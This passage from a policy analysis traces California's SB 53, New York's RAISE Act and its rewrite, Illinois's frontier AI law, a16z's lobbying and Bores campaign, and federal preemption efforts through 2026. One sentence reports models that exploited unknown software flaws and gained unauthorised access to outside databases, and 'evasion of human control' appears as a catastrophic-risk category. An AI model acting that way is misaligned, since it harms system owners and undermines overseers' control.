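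Indirect effects are harder to rule out. Mintz told founders that the law probably wouldn't apply to them but could still affect their business and reputation. A corporate customer might, for example, ask a small supplier for a safety plan like the ones large developers publish. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. A judge could then hold a startup to the practices of OpenAI or Google even though the law did not cover it.

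### The precedent for other states

The governor's office gave McCune some grounds for his larger worry. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), said the law made up for the federal government's failure to act and offered "a model for the nation to follow". The legislature's findings in the statute add that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Transformer reported that legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and another state could copy the law with the lower figure.

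SB 53 includes some limits on fragmentation. It bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of the state's, so a developer would not have to follow both.

The firm's main evidence for a patchwork is the number of state bills. Legislators introduced a thousand or more in 2025, and Ramaswamy and Perault counted over 1,500 in 45 states by March 2026. These counts show strong interest in AI among state legislators, but they are a much weaker measure of what companies must obey, because most bills fail. A Project Liberty newsletter (2025) cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count of about 100 measures enacted in 38 states in 2025, roughly a tenth of the number introduced.

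The counts also don't separate burdensome laws from light ones. Kevin Frazier had already called most of the 2025 bills narrow. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) agreed that most were harmless, but warned that by 2026 numerous bills had real consequences for companies. The numbers are far smaller for frontier models. Only California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on them by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

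A patchwork does seem to be forming elsewhere. Engine, the startup group that had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that states were turning from broad frameworks to narrower rules for particular products and uses, such as chatbots and services for children. A startup with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. This supports McCune's claim that inconsistency is costly, but the firm's proposed remedy would do little about it. A federal law on model development alone would leave most of these rules in place, since rules on uses within a state are largely the kind a16z wants to leave to the states.

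The firm's figure on compliance costs comes from a study of Europe's privacy law. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, the study found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law came into force, while large companies' fell by less than 5%. That is good reason to believe the same rule can hurt small companies more than large ones, because paperwork costs do not shrink in proportion to the business. But the European law applies to companies of any size that handle personal data, while SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The European law is also a single regulation for the whole EU, so the study measures the cost of a broad uniform rule, not of many conflicting ones. A federal law that did not exempt small companies could have the same effect.

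Supporters see a benefit in a state going first. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators have to act before they know much about AI's risks, and that SB 53 will produce some of the missing evidence, including for Congress. The group is not neutral, since co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped lead the experts whose recommendations shaped the law. Still, their argument answers McCune even if one shares his preference for a federal standard, which would presumably be better if Congress could first see how a state's version worked.

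### The transparency a16z would accept

The firm accepted some mandatory disclosure. In April 2025 it gave Axios a counterproposal to the transparency bills then before legislatures, and *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (Axios, 2025) reported that the firm was pitching the idea to policymakers around the country. Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposed a brief fact sheet for each new base model, much like a nutrition label. Startups that adapt another company's model would not have to produce one. Developers could choose to publish more, and Perault gave Anthropic's safety policy as an example of the voluntary competition he hoped for.

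a16z's federal roadmap revised the list in December, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. It dropped the company's location and benchmark scores and added intended uses and the kinds of input and output a model handles. Less powerful models would be exempt, and developers would not have to reveal trade secrets or weights. The new list was noticeably closer to California's short report.

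| Disclosure | AI Model Facts (April 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) | Federal roadmap (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date and languages | Yes | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Intended uses | No | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Terms of use or licence | Yes | All frontier developers, as restrictions on use | Yes |
| Period covered by training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious safety incidents | No | All frontier developers, to the state | No |
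| Safety framework | Voluntary | Large developers | No |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Large developers | No |

California requires almost the same report from a startup with less than $500 million in revenue that a16z proposes. The firm would also require the training-data period, which California doesn't. The other differences concern information about danger. Perault designed his fact sheet for people choosing a product, who may want to know whether a model supports Spanish. California also wanted information for officials who might have to respond to an accident.

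Perault stopped there for a constitutional reason. He argued that under the First Amendment, the government may generally require companies to disclose uncontroversial commercial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome, but that forcing them to speculate about future safety risks makes them "express a view". He relied on two federal appeals court decisions against California, one blocking a duty to assess risks to children online and the other a duty to report on content moderation. His argument has some force against the risk summaries that large developers must publish, but much less against incident reports, which concern things that have already happened.

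Appenzeller doubted the dangers themselves, saying that models could not really innovate and that anything they knew about weapons could probably be found through a Google search. SB 53 already excludes the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. Later evidence has weakened his broader scepticism. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues could cite models that had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

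The roadmap gives such risks more weight than Appenzeller did. Its proposal for federal testing, which is separate from the disclosure list, covers weapons and the evasion of human control, both of which are in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In one respect the proposal goes further than California's law, which relies on developers to assess their own models. But the roadmap doesn't say whether developers would have to submit their models for testing, or what the government should do if a model proved dangerous.

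## November 2025 to December 2026: the election campaign, New York's rewrite and the laws in force

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, was running for Congress in Manhattan while Governor Hochul considered his bill. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helps fund, made him its first target. Hochul signed the bill the next month, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it.

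### The campaign against Alex Bores

a16z, Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The super PAC spent $8 million against Bores in the Democratic primary. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million to support him, among them Public First Action, which Anthropic backs. Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly, won on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote.

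The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, which was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher also pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so a voter who liked the RAISE Act could have picked either. Most voters were probably thinking about other issues, since AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people.

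Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but it's hard to say how much its money contributed, and the nomination still went to a supporter of AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He thought Leading the Future wanted to show them that it would go after anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. That doesn't quite fit Bores, who said he had consulted the industry on his drafts, so any warning was about going ahead over the industry's objections.

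The campaign against Bores did not deter legislators in Illinois, at least. They passed their own frontier model bill by early June, about half a year into the campaign.

### Hochul's rewrite

In her memo on signing the RAISE Act, Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had opened negotiations by proposing SB 53's text almost word for word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that she treated this as her best offer and that the talks at first seemed deadlocked.

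*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that Governor Hochul probably chose California's text because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Senator Gounardes was harsher, accusing tech and venture capital of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". He still called the result the strongest law in the country.

Legislators won back several terms. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York will also have a new AI office that can write rules. The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and the threshold based on computing costs.

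Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
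| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Release ban | Yes, if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
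| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The rewrite removed or changed most of what a16z and the American Innovators Network had attacked. It dropped the release ban, the distillation rule and the running total of training costs, and it adopted the revenue threshold Perault preferred. The act would now place a much lighter burden on the open-source developer in Washington State, the firm's best example of a company the original bill would have covered. If that developer earned less than $500 million a year, it would have to publish a short transparency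 report and report serious incidents, but it would not face the act's main fines, which apply only to large developers.

A revenue test can miss developers of powerful models, though. Route Fifty noted that many advanced developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that developers in countries such as China tend to have lower revenue. A company like Safe Superintelligence could train a very powerful model and still avoid the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

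The amended act also covers some startups that the original would have missed. Suppose a startup spends $60 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The original bill would not have counted this as a frontier model, because it cost less than $100 million. The final act has no cost test, so the startup has the lighter duties, and the act will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. AIN's prediction that the RAISE Act would eventually cover every startup is still a wild exaggeration, but the rewrite moved the law slightly in that direction while making the duties much lighter.

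Large developers have one obligation that was in neither the original bill nor SB 53. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, they must file a statement with the new office and pay a share of its costs. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could include its venture investors. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, so a developer that didn't file for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The filing rule applies only to activity at least partly within the state, which should make it easier to defend against William Jay's constitutional concern about state filing requirements.

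### Washington's attempts at a single standard

In November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). McCune had used nearly the same phrase about SB 53 in September.

Trump followed this on 11 December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an AI Litigation Task Force at the department and the arguments the government might use. a16z had already made two of these arguments in its essays: that state laws burden interstate commerce, and that mandatory safety disclosures are compelled speech under the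 First Amendment.

The order also allowed the administration to threaten some of a state's federal funding if the Commerce Department found its AI laws onerous. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues expected Commerce to object to the RAISE Act and thought a federal lawsuit was likely. Phillips-Robins and Singer were less convinced, and thought the administration could do little to block the act without Congress. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version didn't mention it. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, but Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission had the authority to override state AI laws.

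In a short legislative framework sent in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to let states keep their traditional police powers and control of zoning.

Federal officials then became much more worried about the models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called this a de facto licensing regime, set up hastily under powers not designed for AI. The firm had wanted the federal government to lead, and federal officials had now kept a model off the market, which neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act empowers state officials to do.

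Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American AI Act eight days earlier. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presented it as a request for comments before a formal bill. The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with some passages taken almost verbatim from SB 53. It would also require them to hire independent auditors licensed by a federal agency. In exchange, it would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

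It is unclear how many state laws the phrase "specifically regulating" would displace. Bullock wrote that no existing preemption statute uses it, so courts would have no firm precedent to follow. He would have accepted federal rules on catastrophic risk replacing the three states' rules on the same subject. But he expected courts to read the clause more broadly, and thought the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the clause. He still considered the draft's federal rules the best anyone had proposed, largely because they would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

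On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin saying that the bill focused on only a handful of companies. Perault distrusts this kind of assurance. In November Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with how to regulate frontier AI.

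### "I feel like we have lost it"

McCune and Perault praised the White House framework in a 2026 a16z podcast, *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. McCune said the president and his advisers deserved a lot of credit, and Perault was pleased that the framework targeted harms such as fraud and contained few rules on development. McCune thought Congress might pass legislation by the end of the year, but said he wouldn't be surprised if it took another two years.

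They were less happy with how the argument over preemption had gone. McCune thought the public conversation had lost touch with reality. Perault replied that the firm should take responsibility for the problem. "I feel like we have lost it," he said, adding that the general perception had moved against the firm. He blamed this partly on scepticism about AI and partly on the word "moratorium", which people did not respond to. McCune still maintained that the 2025 moratorium had been the right idea and "almost got done", although the Senate had voted nearly unanimously to remove it.

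Perault distinguished the moratorium from the firm's own view. The moratorium would have spared state laws that apply to everyone, such as an ordinary fraud statute. The firm would also accept a state fraud law specifically about AI, because such a law punishes harmful use.

He and McCune gave some evidence that state bills are a real problem for startups. Perault said the firm had warned one of its portfolio companies about a bill that the company hadn't been tracking and that would essentially have put it out of business. He named neither the company nor the state, so the story can't be checked. He also described an early draft of a Tennessee bill that would have made using AI for work that requires a licence, such as law or medicine, a class A felony, the same class as murder. The draft sounds extreme, though Perault said the bill had since become much better. The bill also dealt with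 how people use AI, which the firm would leave to the states to regulate.

The firm opposes a federal version of SB 53. McCune said Democrats wanted to add one to the White House framework. He doubted that such safety reports keep people safe, and said they favour the companies with the most lawyers. Perault said these were "things we would strongly oppose", because they would leave startups at a significant disadvantage. But a national version would largely remove the patchwork of state rules on frontier models, and California's law already exempts smaller companies from the safety framework requirement. The firm must therefore object to this kind of rule itself, as well as to the cost of obeying several states at once.

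Perault also clarified part of what a16z's federal roadmap had left open about testing. He would welcome a range of government benchmarks that startups could afford to use, with customers free to judge the results. He would call it licensing if a developer had to reach a certain score before releasing a model. He thought a test devised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing, would be workable for now, but feared that a few large companies would come to shape it. He had similar worries about voluntary schemes in which developers certified by an outside organisation get some protection from lawsuits.

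This would make the Great American AI Act an awkward bargain for the firm. Its preemption clause almost exactly follows the firm's own distinction between development and use, but the firm would have to accept safety frameworks and compulsory audits, which go further than the certification schemes Perault already disliked.

### Three state laws and their first results

SB 53's first months in force suggest that complying can be fairly easy. Bullock reported that xAI met the law's requirements with a bare-bones framework that described its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make the company say more. This weakens the claim that the law is a heavy burden, at least for a developer content to do the minimum. It also gives some support to McCune's doubt that the documents make anyone safer, although Bullock found that xAI's competitors, which include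 Anthropic and OpenAI, typically published more under the same law.

Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives detailed enough reports of serious incidents. Phillips-Robins and Singer had pointed out in February that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive. If officials don't read an incident report, the developer has done the work of filing it without making anyone safer.

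In 2026, Illinois enacted the third frontier AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its transparency rules are substantially the same as California's, but it also requires independent audits. Bullock thought the audit rules were well designed for a state law but saw a weakness in letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors may compete to be the least demanding, and the law gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed rules that might prevent this.

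A developer that operates in all three states can therefore write one safety framework and use it nearly everywhere. It would also need to report incidents to New York in a fifth of the time California allows, file New York's ownership statement, and hire an auditor for Illinois. California's law also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, which New York's does not, though Phillips-Robins and Singer thought New York's general whistleblower law might already cover them. They argued in February that the worst fears about many conflicting state rules had not come true for frontier AI. Illinois's audit requirement has since made the rules somewhat less uniform, and New York's new office could add reporting requirements. Even so, the differences are modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

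The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the first public evidence on California's law should start to appear at about the same time. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries from 1 January 2027 of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's thresholds are due by the same day. New York's office will publish its first report a year later.
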